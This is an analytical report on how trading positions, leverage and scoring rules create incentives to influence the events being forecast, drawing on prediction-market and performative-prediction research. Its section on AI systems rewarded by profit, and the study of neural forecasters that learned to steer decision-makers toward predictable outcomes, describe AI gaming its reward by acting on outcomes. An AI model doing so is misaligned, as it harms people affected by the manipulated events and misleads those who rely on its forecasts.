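# Position Size and a Trader's Incentive to Influence the Events It Bets On

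## Event contracts, positions and scored forecasts

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts about future events, such as who will win an election or how much snow will fall on a given day. The two largest are Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Journalists, campaigns and officials who never trade use the prices as running estimates of how likely the events are. An older way to get such estimates is to ask forecasters for probabilities and score their answers once the outcome is known.

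Event contracts and scored forecasts both reward people for being right about the future, and both work best when those people can't influence it. Traders can't change where a hurricane makes landfall, but a referee can call a foul and an official can resign on a chosen day, so a contract on either event gives somebody a way to earn money by bringing it about. This report covers how that incentive depends on the size of a trader's position, whether a scored forecaster has the same incentive, and how often people act on it. These questions also apply to AI systems that earn reward through trading profit and can act outside the market. The report also covers what limits on positions, contracts and rewards can do.

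### The contract and its price

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these contracts in the United States. Its proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), uses "event contract" for derivatives that often have this yes-or-no payoff. Neither the governing statute nor the existing regulations define the term.

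A contract might cost $0.05 and pay $1 if a certain bill becomes law by the end of the year. If the true chance is 5%, the contract pays $0.05 on average and the buyer breaks even. Traders buy if they think the chance is higher and sell if they think it is lower, and the price settles somewhere among their estimates. People therefore read a price of $0.05 as a probability of about 5%.

A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. The legal scholars Macey and Enriques (2026) review the evidence in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* and find that prices are informative but systematically biased, with cheap contracts tending to cost too much and expensive ones too little. They cite an analysis of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in which low-priced contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied. A typical $0.05 contract therefore probably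 has a somewhat less than 5% chance of winning. Traders' attitudes to risk can also move a price away from their average belief.

### Positions, outlay and stake

In every contract, the buyer of "yes" is long and collects if the event happens, while the holder of "no" is short and collects if it does not. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day. One participant buys it from another at $0.75, and 10 inches fall. The long side receives $1, a gain of $0.25, and the short side loses the $0.25 it in effect put up.

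A trader's position is the net number of contracts they hold on one side. Someone with 1,000 "yes" contracts and 400 "no" contracts on the same event has a position of 600 "yes", because each pair of one "yes" and one "no" pays $1 whatever happens.

A position's outlay is what the trader pays for it. Its stake, as used here, is the difference between the trader's wealth if the event happens and the trader's wealth if it does not. The two are easily confused because "stake" means the outlay in everyday betting. A trader who buys 10,000 contracts at $0.05 each has an outlay of $500. The trader gains $9,500 if the event happens and loses $500 if it does not, so the stake is $10,000, or 20 times the outlay.

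A trader who starts with wealth W and buys N contracts at price c ends with W − cN + N if they pay out and W − cN if they don't. The difference is N dollars, whatever the price.

| Price | Outlay for 10,000 contracts | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $500 | $9,500 | $500 | $10,000 |
| $0.50 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $0.95 | $9,500 | $500 | $9,500 | $10,000 |

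A trader's stake in an event can be many times the outlay. Macey and Enriques discuss purchases of a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by January 31, 2026. They treat the purchases as trading on inside knowledge. The contracts cost $38,533, at an average price of about 7.4 cents each, and made a profit of about $485,346. Those figures imply a position of roughly 524,000 contracts and therefore a stake of about $524,000, more than 13 times the outlay.

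Because the definition refers to wealth, interests outside the market also count. Suppose a ski shop earns $10,000 more if the big snowfall comes, and its owner holds 10,000 "no" contracts on that snowfall. The owner has a large position but no stake, because the contracts pay $10,000 if the snowfall doesn't come, which offsets the shop's missed earnings. For a trader with no outside interest in the event, the stake in dollars equals the position in contracts.

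### Leverage, built in and borrowed

A contract priced at $0.05 pays $1 if it wins, which is 20 times its price, so a trader can buy a large stake with a small sum and no borrowing. This built-in leverage equals 1 divided by the price, so it falls to 2 at $0.50 and about 1.05 at $0.95.

Leverage in the strict sense means using borrowing or margin to hold a larger position than one's own money could buy. Margin is a deposit that covers only part of the cost. Suppose a trader has $500 and a broker asks for a 20% deposit. The trader can now buy $2,500 worth of the $0.05 contract, which is 50,000 contracts instead of 10,000. The low price gives leverage of 20 times and the loan gives 5 times, so together they make the stake 100 times the trader's own money, or $50,000. If the event does not happen, the contracts are worthless and the trader still owes the broker $2,000. If the trader cannot pay,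 the broker bears that loss and the trader's stake falls to $48,000, with only $500 of the trader's own money at risk.

Whether a trader can build such a position depends on the exchange's margin rules and position limits, and on finding people to take the other side. The number of contracts is not fixed, because an exchange can create new ones instantly and at no cost, as Macey and Enriques point out. But they also note that many of these markets have few waiting orders, which limits how much a trader can buy before the price moves.

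### How large the markets are

Published size figures, like everyday speech, often leave unclear whether an amount is outlay or payout. The usual "volume" figure measures potential payouts, not the cash that traders paid, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). For October 2026, a record month, the venture investor a16z crypto put volume at $123.6 billion and cash paid at $22.7 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Traders therefore paid an average of about 18 cents per dollar of potential payout, so the typical dollar of volume had considerable built-in leverage.

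Neither number measures how much anyone stands to gain from an event, because a contract that changes hands ten times adds to volume ten times. Volume also includes wash trading, in which traders buy from themselves to look active. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that this made up about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume. Open interest, the sum of contracts still outstanding, is the better guide. Holloway and Hackett, in *Charts*, describe it as tracking the capital that remains at risk. It reached $3.1 billion in October, by a16z crypto's count.

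### Scored forecasts

A scored forecaster states a probability instead of buying a contract, and a formula calculates a score from that probability and the outcome. The best-known formula for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score always falls between 0, the best possible, and 1, the worst. A forecaster who gives the bill a 5% chance of passing scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if it fails and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if it passes.

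The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best on average by stating a true belief. The proof takes one line. Let the forecaster believe the probability is q and state p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the statement, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% and says so expects a score of 0.0475. Saying 20% instead raises the expected score to 0.07. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives the general definition and calls a rule strictly proper when every statement other than the true belief has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper.

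A proper scoring rule reliably rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about the average score, not its riskiness, and ignores any later effects of the prediction. Ban shows how the second condition fails in a market designed by the economist Robin Hanson, in which each trader replaces the market's current probability with a new one and receives the improvement in score. In Ban's example, an expert gets one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. Any two differing clues together reveal the exact answer. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public will work out the answer on Monday and leave the expert nothing to add. If the expert stays silent on Sunday, there is a 75% chance that the expert can announce the answer on Tuesday. The expert therefore does better by staying silent on Sunday if the scoring rule pays enough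 extra for an exact answer.

The expert in that example could not affect the answer. The algebra above makes the same assumption by treating q as fixed. A forecaster who can act on the event partly chooses q, and the proof covers only the choice of p. Reporting the resulting q honestly is still best. But the remaining term, q(1 − q), shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to, so the expected score also depends on what the forecaster does to influence the event.

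### Moving a price and moving an outcome

A trader can try to profit by distorting a contract's price without influencing the event. Buying a candidate's contracts heavily might push their price from $0.40 to $0.50 and make the candidate look stronger, and spreading false rumours might do the same. Macey and Enriques call the heavy buying trade-based manipulation and consider it usually self-defeating, because the trader overpays for contracts that will still settle at $0 or $1. Unless the trader can fool someone into buying them in time, the trader loses money to better-informed traders on the other side. Macey and Enriques report that past attempts in political betting markets mostly moved prices briefly before they were rapidly corrected.

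Outcome influence is action that changes the event or the record that settles the contract. If a referee holds contracts on a foul and then calls one, the price correctly rises to $1. Better-informed traders usually defend a market against manipulation by correcting the price, but here they have no error to correct. Macey and Enriques call this action-based manipulation. They regard it as almost unheard of in stock markets, where one trader can seldom change the fortunes of a large company, and as a more serious danger where a contract depends on one person's decision. Traders are restrained by the effort and money the action takes and by the expected punishment if someone finds out.

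The definition mentions the record because contracts pay according to a settlement source, which is the measurement, report or price that decides whether the event counts as having happened. No trader can make it snow in New York, but someone with access to the official gauge could tamper with the reading, and the contract would pay according to the false reading. An employee who chooses which source resolves a disputed contract could also change the payout without affecting the event.

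In contracts on asset prices, the event and its settlement source are nearly the same thing. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, describe a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its opening price. The settlement source is an oracle, an outside service that combines Bitcoin prices from many exchanges into one figure. A trader who holds the "up" side can buy Bitcoin just before the close to try to raise that figure. Although this purchase is a trade, it belongs with the referee's foul and the doctored gauge because it acts on the number that settles the contract. The candidate's supporter in the earlier example changed only the contract's price. Dai and colleagues contrast this contract with established ones on elections, policy decisions and sport, whose outcomes they treat as outside the traders' control.

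### AI systems rewarded by profit

An AI system can be given the goal of trading profit in three ways, which affect it differently. A developer can train it on profit, which adjusts the model's parameters toward whatever behaviour made money. A firm can run many versions and keep the ones with the best returns. Or a user can instruct a general-purpose model to make as much money as possible.

A model may refuse part of an instruction because of its other training, including any training against cheating. Selection can favour a model that influences events without any instruction or intent. If one version out of a thousand happens to earn its returns by affecting outcomes, a firm that looks only at returns will keep that version and may never learn why it did well. Training can also reinforce this behaviour directly if the system could act on events or settlement sources while it was learning.

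## The gain from changing an outcome, for a scored forecaster and for a trader

A forecaster who can change q, the chance of an event, can improve their expected Brier score, q(1 − q), without forecasting any better. A trader who can change q changes the average payout of every contract they hold. The forecaster's gain is capped on each question, while the trader's gain grows in proportion to the position.

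### A forecaster's gain

Suppose a forecaster has already reported a probability r and cannot revise it. Turning a "no" into a "yes" lowers, and so improves, the Brier score by

r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1.

A forecaster who reported a 95% chance gains 0.9 in score by making the event happen when it otherwise would not have. The same change makes no difference to the score of a forecaster who reported 50%, and it lowers the score of one who reported 5% by 0.9. The largest possible gain is 1, which requires a report of 100%. If an action raises the event's probability by D without making the event certain, the expected score changes by D(2r − 1), where r is the reported probability.

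A forecaster who acts before reporting can allow for the action in the report. If the action moves the chance from p to p′ and the forecaster then honestly reports p′, the expected score improves by

p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′).

The product p(1 − p) ranges from 0 to 0.25 and is largest when p is 50%. The forecaster therefore gains at most 0.25, by turning an even chance into a certainty in either direction. Acting before reporting gains the forecaster (p′ − p)² more than acting after an honest report of p, because it avoids the penalty for a report that the action has made out of date.

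The same arithmetic explains why scored forecasters avoid hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p, even if the forecaster knows the exact probability of the others. For an average of 0.0475, p is 5%, so the cutoffs are 5% and 95%. Likewise, an honest forecaster who influences an event that has a 5% probability gains only by pushing that probability below 5% or above 95%.

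### The logarithmic score

The ceiling of 1 exists because a Brier score can't be worse than 1. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, has no such limit. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened, so the best possible score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train large language models on this score with the sign reversed.

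With the report fixed at r, turning a "no" into a "yes" now improves the score by

ln r − ln(1 − r) = ln(r/(1 − r)).

Under the logarithmic score, the gain from changing the outcome to match the report is 4.6 for a report of 99% and 13.8 for a report of 99.9999%, and grows without limit as the report approaches 100%. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a forecast giving zero probability to a possible outcome has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity but a finite expected Brier score.

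Suppose a forecaster has given an event a 99.9999% probability and then learns that it won't happen unless they step in. At $1,000 a point, stepping in is worth about $13,800 under the logarithmic score and just under $1,000 under the Brier score. The large incentive appears only after the bad news. A forecaster who acts first and then reports honestly gains at most ln 2, or about 0.69 points, on a yes-or-no question, even under the logarithmic score. To limit the incentive after the report is in, a client has to use a bounded scoring rule or refuse extreme reports.

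### A trader's gain

Each contract pays $1 with probability q, so raising q by D adds D dollars to its average payout. For a trader with N contracts the action is worth ND dollars, and it pays when

ND > K,

where K is the cost of influence, including expected punishment. The purchase price does not appear, because the trader has spent that money whether or not they act. The condition assumes that the trader cares about average profit and not about its riskiness.

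Suppose a contract on an event with a 5% chance costs $0.05, and a trader spends $1,000 on 20,000 contracts. An action that costs $15,000 would raise the chance to 55%, which adds $0.50 to the expected value of each contract. The action is worth $10,000 to this trader, less than it costs, so the trader doesn't take it. A second trader puts up $1,000, borrows another $4,000, and buys 100,000 contracts. The same action is worth $50,000 to the second trader, more than it costs.

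| | Own money only | Five times leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of the action | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the action | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Net gain from acting | −$5,000 | $35,000 |

Both traders have the same opinion, the same $1,000 and the same opportunity to act, but only the levered trader gains from acting. The break-even position is 30,000 contracts. Even after the action, the event fails to happen 45% of the time, and the levered trader then loses $5,000 on the contracts and the $15,000 cost of the action. If the trader would default on the $4,000 loan after a loss, the stake is $96,000 and the action is still worth $48,000.

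The same action leaves an honest forecaster worse off even if it costs nothing. It worsens the expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.2475, because an event with a 55% chance is much harder to predict than one with a 5% chance. If the forecaster has already reported 5% and can't revise it, the expected score worsens to 0.4975.

When a trader has outside interests in the event, N in the condition is the stake, not the position. Robin Hanson gives an example in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). An employee stands to gain $200 in professional reputation if a project finishes on time, and pays $50 for a contract that pays $100 if it is late. The employee is still $100 better off if the project is on time, so they have no reason to delay it. With three such contracts, the employee would be $100 better off if the project were late.

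### Likely events and long shots

The honest forecaster and the levered trader have opposite incentives to influence the same event. The table below shows how these incentives depend on the event's starting chance. In each row, an action raises that chance by 5 percentage points. The forecasters' original belief matched the starting chance, and the trader spent $1,000 on "yes" contracts at a price equal to it. Positive numbers are gains.

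| Starting chance | Forecaster, report already fixed | Forecaster, honest report after acting | Trader with $1,000 outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.045 | −0.0425 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.0025 | $100 |
| 95% | 0.045 | 0.0475 | $53 |

The forecaster does best by making a likely event more likely or an unlikely event less likely, while the trader does best by betting on an unlikely event and making it more likely. If each trader could make the event certain, a $1,000 position bought at $0.05 would rise in value by $19,000, while one bought at $0.95 would rise by about $53. The first gain is 361 times the second because the lower price buys 19 times as many contracts and each can rise 19 times as much.

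A trader can also gain from making a likely outcome more certain. Someone who holds "no" contracts on the 5% event gains from preventing it, as the forecaster does. But those contracts cost $0.95 each, so $1,000 buys about 1,053 of them, and preventing the event adds only $53 to their value.

These figures leave out the money and effort needed to influence an event, which may be much greater for a long shot. Many events have a 5% chance because they are hard to bring about, and a large position doesn't make them easier. The incentive matters most where an event is unlikely only because nobody has had a reason to cause it, such as the resignation of an official who has no plans to resign but could do so tomorrow.

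### How position and action reinforce each other

In the worked case the trader could take one action or none. Often a trader can choose how hard to push. Suppose that raising the chance by D costs kD²/2, so that each further percentage point costs more than the last. The trader then chooses D to maximise

ND − kD²/2.

A further small increase in the chance is worth N per unit and costs kD per unit. The net value is highest when these are equal, at D = N/k, where it is N²/(2k). Doubling the position therefore doubles the most profitable increase in the chance and quadruples the profit from acting.

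To match the earlier case, let k be $120,000, so that a 50-point increase costs $15,000. The trader with 20,000 contracts now spends $1,667 to raise the chance by about 17 points, for a net gain of $1,667. The trader with 100,000 contracts raises it by about 83 points for a net gain of $41,667, which is 25 times as much from a position five times as large.

The smaller trader did not act before because the only action available was too expensive. When cheaper, milder actions are available, even a trader with a small position gains from exerting a little influence. A real trader may still face a fixed deterrent, such as the risk of prosecution for any interference at all. In that case, acting is again worthwhile only above a minimum position size.

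The quadratic growth stops when the event becomes certain. Starting from 5%, the chance can rise by at most 95 points, which the trader reaches with 114,000 contracts. Beyond that, each additional contract adds $0.95 to the value of acting.

The reinforcement also works in the other direction, because a trader who plans to act has a reason to buy more. A contract priced at $0.05 is worth about $0.88 to the levered trader in this example, who will raise the chance that it pays out to about 88%. Dai and colleagues find the same effect in their model of Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts. The manipulator pays $0.50 for a contract that is worth more to her because she can make a late Bitcoin purchase that helps it pay out.

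A forecaster's report and actions also reinforce each other, since a more confident report increases the gain from bringing the event about. But a forecaster can't report more than 100%, so it can gain at most one Brier point by changing the outcome.

### Building the position

Buying contracts pushes up their price, so a trader who starts with none can't assume that all of them will cost $0.05. As an illustration, suppose that each contract bought raises the price by L dollars and that the trader buys gradually. The last of N contracts then costs LN more than the first, and the average one costs LN/2 more. If the price started at the true chance and the trader has no other edge, the whole plan earns

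ND − LN²/2 − kD²/2.

With the best effort, D = N/k, this becomes (N²/2)(1/k − L), which is positive only if Lk is below 1. Buying N contracts raises the price by LN and makes it worthwhile to raise the chance by N/k. The plan therefore makes money only if the chance rises more than the price does.

With k at $120,000, the trader loses money at any size if 1,000 contracts move the price by a cent, because Lk is then 1.2. If they move it by half a cent, Lk is 0.6 and the trader can profit. The most profitable plan is then to make the event certain and buy until the price reaches $1. The trader spends about $100,000 on 190,000 contracts and about $54,000 on the action, for a profit of about $36,000. Someone with only $1,000 would need a great deal of credit to carry out the full plan.

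The exact threshold depends on how the trader buys. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) describes a standard model of informed trading in which the trader pays the final price on the whole order. Under that rule, this plan requires Lk to be below one half. Neither threshold applies to someone who already holds contracts bought cheaply, for whom the test is still ND > K.

Real prices also respond to trades less consistently than the illustration assumes. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports mostly negative estimates of L on Polymarket from 2022 to 2026, as though buying lowered the price. The likely cause is that prices converge on $0 or $1 as contracts approach settlement. In a study of 600 markets over 28 days, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found L the most fragile of the measures it tested, and its sign sometimes flipped. *Fill-Side Behavioral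 Concentration on Polymarket* (2026) warns against treating such estimates as stable properties of a thin market. Readers therefore can't use a published value of L to work out which events are at risk.

The stake has two firmer limits that don't depend on a formula for prices. Every "yes" contract has a "no" holder on the other side, so no trader's position can exceed the contract's open interest. Someone also has to agree to sell. For the levered trader to buy 100,000 contracts at $0.05, sellers must put up $95,000 for a chance to earn $5,000. If they suspect the buyer can bring the event about, they will demand a much higher price or refuse to sell.

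Market depth, the quantity of orders waiting near the current price, determines how quickly the price rises as the trader buys. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* finds that depth varies with a contract's price and tends to be greater in markets that last longer and have more trading volume. The same trader could therefore build a dangerous position in one contract but not in another.

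Hanson concludes in *Information Markets* that thin markets are, other things equal, poor places to profit from sabotage. He makes an exception for small-scale events that one person can easily affect, such as whether a company project meets its deadline. His blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* applies the same reasoning to prediction markets, where traders usually have much less money at stake than in stock markets. A thin market keeps N small in the condition ND > K, but this offers little protection if K is also small.

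### When a capped gain is enough

The incentive can be large even when the score has a ceiling, because it also depends on how much money a point is worth. If a client pays W dollars per Brier point, a forecaster with a fixed report r has the same stake in the outcome as a trader with W(2r − 1) contracts. At $100,000 a point, a forecaster who reported 95% has a stake of $90,000, close to that of the levered trader.

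The client sets W, however, while traders choose their own N and can increase it by borrowing. Higher pay also doesn't change the direction of the incentive. At $100,000 a point, the honest forecaster in the worked case would lose $20,000 by raising the event's chance from 5% to 55%.

Prizes can change which outcome a forecaster gains from. Sempere and Lawsen point out that if only the top forecaster wins, predicting something surprising may be best, since everyone else will have predicted the most likely outcome. They simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions competed against 30 others. Honest reports put this forecaster in the top three 13.46% of the time, and distorting two reports raised that to 17.3%. The simulation did not let anyone influence events, but a forecaster who has predicted a surprise and will win a prize if it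 happens has much the same interest in it as a trader who holds a long shot.

Relative scoring has a similar effect without any prize. Some competitions compare a forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster secretly raises the chance to 55% and reports that. The forecaster's expected score is then better than the crowd's by (0.55 − 0.05)², or 0.25. Under ordinary Brier scoring, the same action worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.20. Hanson's markets, which pay traders for improving on the previous probability, have the same property as relative scoring. A forecaster who moves the probability from r₀ to r has a stake of 2(r − r₀) points in the event, which is positive for any upward move, however unlikely the event. The stake is still limited, but relative scoring removes the forecaster's preference for making likely events more certain.

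A forecaster can also gain on many questions at once. The fall of a government might settle hundreds of questions about its budget and ministers. If an action makes the answers to 1,000 questions certain when each outcome had a 50% chance, an honest forecaster gains 250 points in total. If a platform lets people choose how many related questions to answer, they can increase their possible gain much as a trader can by choosing a larger position, although each answer adds only a limited amount.

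Making a likely outcome more certain can also do harm. Hudson warns that scoring could reward pushing the world towards more predictable outcomes, with possible harm to health care or the economy. In the extreme case, a dead person is easier to predict than a living one. Whether a forecaster would cause such harm to gain at most 0.25 points depends on how much it values a point and how much it would lose by acting, and if it would lose nothing, any gain is enough.

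### Influence through the forecast itself

The easiest way for a forecaster to change an outcome is often through the forecast itself. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Predicting either number makes it wrong, because 90% triggers the care and 20% does not. The best score comes from predicting exactly 70%, the highest prediction that doesn't trigger the care. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any prediction that triggers it. The predictor improves its expected score by at least 0.28 without doing anything beyond making the forecast, and the patient goes without treatment that would probably have worked.

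Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the event it describes. Oesterheld and colleagues treat such a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the report's effect. Their example is a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers respond to the prediction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A forecaster choosing among these honest reports would avoid 60% but would be indifferent between 10%, where the bank will probably survive, and 90%, where it will probably fail.

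When forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is usually not honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where an honest report doesn't score best, even when only one honest report exists. They also prove that if the way events respond to forecasts varies smoothly and randomly, the best report short of complete certainty almost never matches the forecaster's belief.

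Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a simple model in which the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. The chance of the event moves a fraction α of the way from its original value p towards the forecast. If α is less than one half and nobody checks the forecast, the best report under the Brier score is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0% and 100%. With α at 0.2 and an original chance of 70%, the forecaster does best by saying 76.7%, which moves the chance to 71.3%. With an original chance of 5%, the best report is 0%, which lowers the chance to 4% and improves the expected score from 0.0475 to 0.04. Forecasters exaggerate in whichever direction is already more likely. In a second model, extreme forecasts push the chance back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home, and forecasters understate their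 confidence instead.

The distortion is limited when the forecast has little influence. For a yes-or-no question scored by the Brier rule, the bound in Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the gap between the best report and the event's resulting chance is at most α times the report's distance from 50%. If α is 0.2, the gap can't exceed 10 percentage points. Other proper rules can in principle make the gap arbitrarily small on yes-or-no questions, but only by rewarding accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No proper rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

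Chan also considers audits, in which a penalty becomes more likely the further the report is from the original chance. Larger penalties bring reports closer to honesty, but no finite penalty makes them fully honest under a strictly proper rule, except at 0%, 50% and 100%. Flat pay with audits does work in the model, because the forecaster gains nothing from the score and has only a penalty to avoid. However, the auditor must somehow know the original chance, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) also finds that, with n forecasters, rules that never reward harmful actions can cost about n times as much as ordinary ones.

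Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's predictions stay close to honest ones if each trader has only a small weight in setting the price, but this result covers only influence through the price. A trader who can act directly on the event still gains ND, however little their purchases affect the market's prediction.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasters may have even more influence when they advise someone who is choosing between options. Hudson gives an example where the decision-maker wants to maximise the chance of success. Option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 25% of the time. An honest forecast leads the decision-maker to choose A and gives the forecaster an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If the forecaster falsely says that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected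 score rises to −0.56. The false claim about A is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't try A. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) identifies the same weakness in payments for advice, where the usual argument for honesty fails if the client always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen option.

Hudson's remedy is to score at least two forecasters and pay each one the difference between their own score and the average of the others'. Steering the decision-maker to an option that is easier to predict improves everyone's expected score equally, so the difference stays the same and nobody gains. Each forecaster can still gain by being more accurate than the others about the chosen option. If the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast whenever forecasters disagree about an option, the decision-maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium. Hudson also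 proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this.

Hudson trained neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions in a small artificial environment. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their scores on the chosen actions improved, but their predictions became less accurate overall and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained on zero-sum scores didn't learn to do this, and zero-sum training reduced the steering in networks that had already learned it.

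The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* leaves relaxing that assumption to future work, although the experiment also worked with predictors that differed somewhat. The assumption matters a lot when a forecaster can act in secret. If one forecaster has secretly raised an event's chance from 5% to 55%, a rival who doesn't know will still say 5%, and the first forecaster gains an expected 0.25 points from the rival. Zero-sum scoring then rewards making the unlikely event more likely, which an ordinary Brier score would have penalised.

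## Game models of traders who can affect the event

A trader is seldom the only person who can affect an event. Someone on the other side of the contract may try to influence it in the opposite direction, and other people may change their prices if they suspect interference. Game models account for these responses by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

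### Acting on value instead of price

The terms "trade-based" and "action-based" manipulation come from *Stock Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992). The paper's third class, information-based manipulation, relies on false statements or rumours. *Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation* (2013) summarises the action-based class as including actions that change only an asset's perceived value. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) retells Allen and Gale's example of the American Steel and Wire Company. Its managers sold the company's stock short, announced that they were shutting its mills, bought the stock back after the price fell, and reopened the mills.

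Influencing an outcome is a form of action-based manipulation, but it is simpler than the steel managers' scheme. The managers had to buy back the stock while other people still believed in the shutdown, whereas a trader who makes an event happen can wait for the contract to pay without fooling anyone. Trade-based manipulation is usually self-defeating, but *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) cites Allen and Gale's finding that it can be profitable if other traders can't tell whether a large buyer has private information.

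Allen and Gale note that the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 barred managers from selling their own firm's shares short. An employee who buys "no" contracts on the firm's project makes much the same bet.

### Employees who bet on their own project

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, give what they believe is the first formal analysis of outcome influence in a prediction market. In their model, a company opens a market on whether a project will meet its deadline, and the traders are employees who can help or hinder the project. The "yes" asset pays $1 if the project is on time, and the "no" asset pays $1 if it is late. Anyone can buy one of each for $1, so the two prices sum to $1, and the price of the "yes" asset, p, determines the price of the other.

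The traders start with different opinions about the project. Each then receives a private clue and chooses a push, m, which is positive if it helps the project and negative if it harms it. Pushes act on the log-odds of success, ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the chance of success as a particular trader sees it:

ln(π/(1 − π)) = the trader's original log-odds + everyone's clues + everyone's pushes.

A push costs c(m), which rises more and more steeply as the push gets larger. Harming the project costs as much as helping it by the same amount.

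Ottaviani and Sørensen first prove that a trader helps the project if and only if they hold more "yes" contracts than "no" contracts. The traders have no outside interest in the project, so each one's stake equals their position, x. A trader with a positive x gains from success, so helping has some value to them, while a trader with a negative x gains from delay.

To find the size of the push, let u be the value the trader places on a given final wealth. The best push satisfies

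π(1 − π)[u(W₁) − u(W₀)] = c′(m)[πu′(W₁) + (1 − π)u′(W₀)],

where W₁ is the trader's wealth after success and W₀ is their wealth after failure. The left side is the benefit of pushing slightly harder. A small push raises the chance of success by π(1 − π) per unit, and the bracket is how much better off success leaves the trader. The right side is the extra cost, c′(m), multiplied by the average value of a dollar, because the trader pays for the push whatever happens.

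If every dollar is worth the same to the trader, utility is linear and the condition becomes

c′(m) = π(1 − π)x.

For a given chance of success, the marginal cost the trader will accept is proportional to the position, as in the linear payoff derived earlier. The new factor, π(1 − π), is small when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, because its probability is then harder to change. A push of 1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 5% chance only to 12.5%.

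Long shots are less attractive to influence if each action adds the same amount to an event's log-odds than if it adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose a trader has spent $1,000 on contracts priced at the event's true chance. A small increase in the log-odds is worth $950 per unit if that chance is 5%, $500 if it is 50% and $50 if it is 95%. The long shot is still the best event to influence, but influencing it is worth less than twice as much as influencing the 50% event, compared with ten times as much when actions add percentage points.

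### Risk aversion

A trader with linear utility who can buy at a fixed price never wants to stop buying a contract that looks cheap. Something else has to limit the position, such as the trader's capital. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the limit comes from risk aversion. They assume constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a trader's dislike of a particular dollar gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. A single number, A, measures that dislike, and 1/A is the trader's risk tolerance in dollars. The trader then buys

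x = (1/A) × (the trader's log-odds − the market's log-odds)

contracts, and the condition for the push becomes

c′(m) = (π − p)/A.

Since π − p can't exceed 1, the trader never pays a marginal cost above 1/A, however large the position. The table below gives the value of a small push to a trader whose risk tolerance is $10,000. The last column gives the value of the same push to a trader with the same position and belief but linear utility.

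| Price | Trader's belief | Contracts held | Value of a push, risk-averse | Value of a push, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 21,972 | $4,000 | $5,493 |
| 50% | 90% | 21,972 | $4,000 | $1,978 |
| 50% | 99% | 45,951 | $4,900 | $455 |

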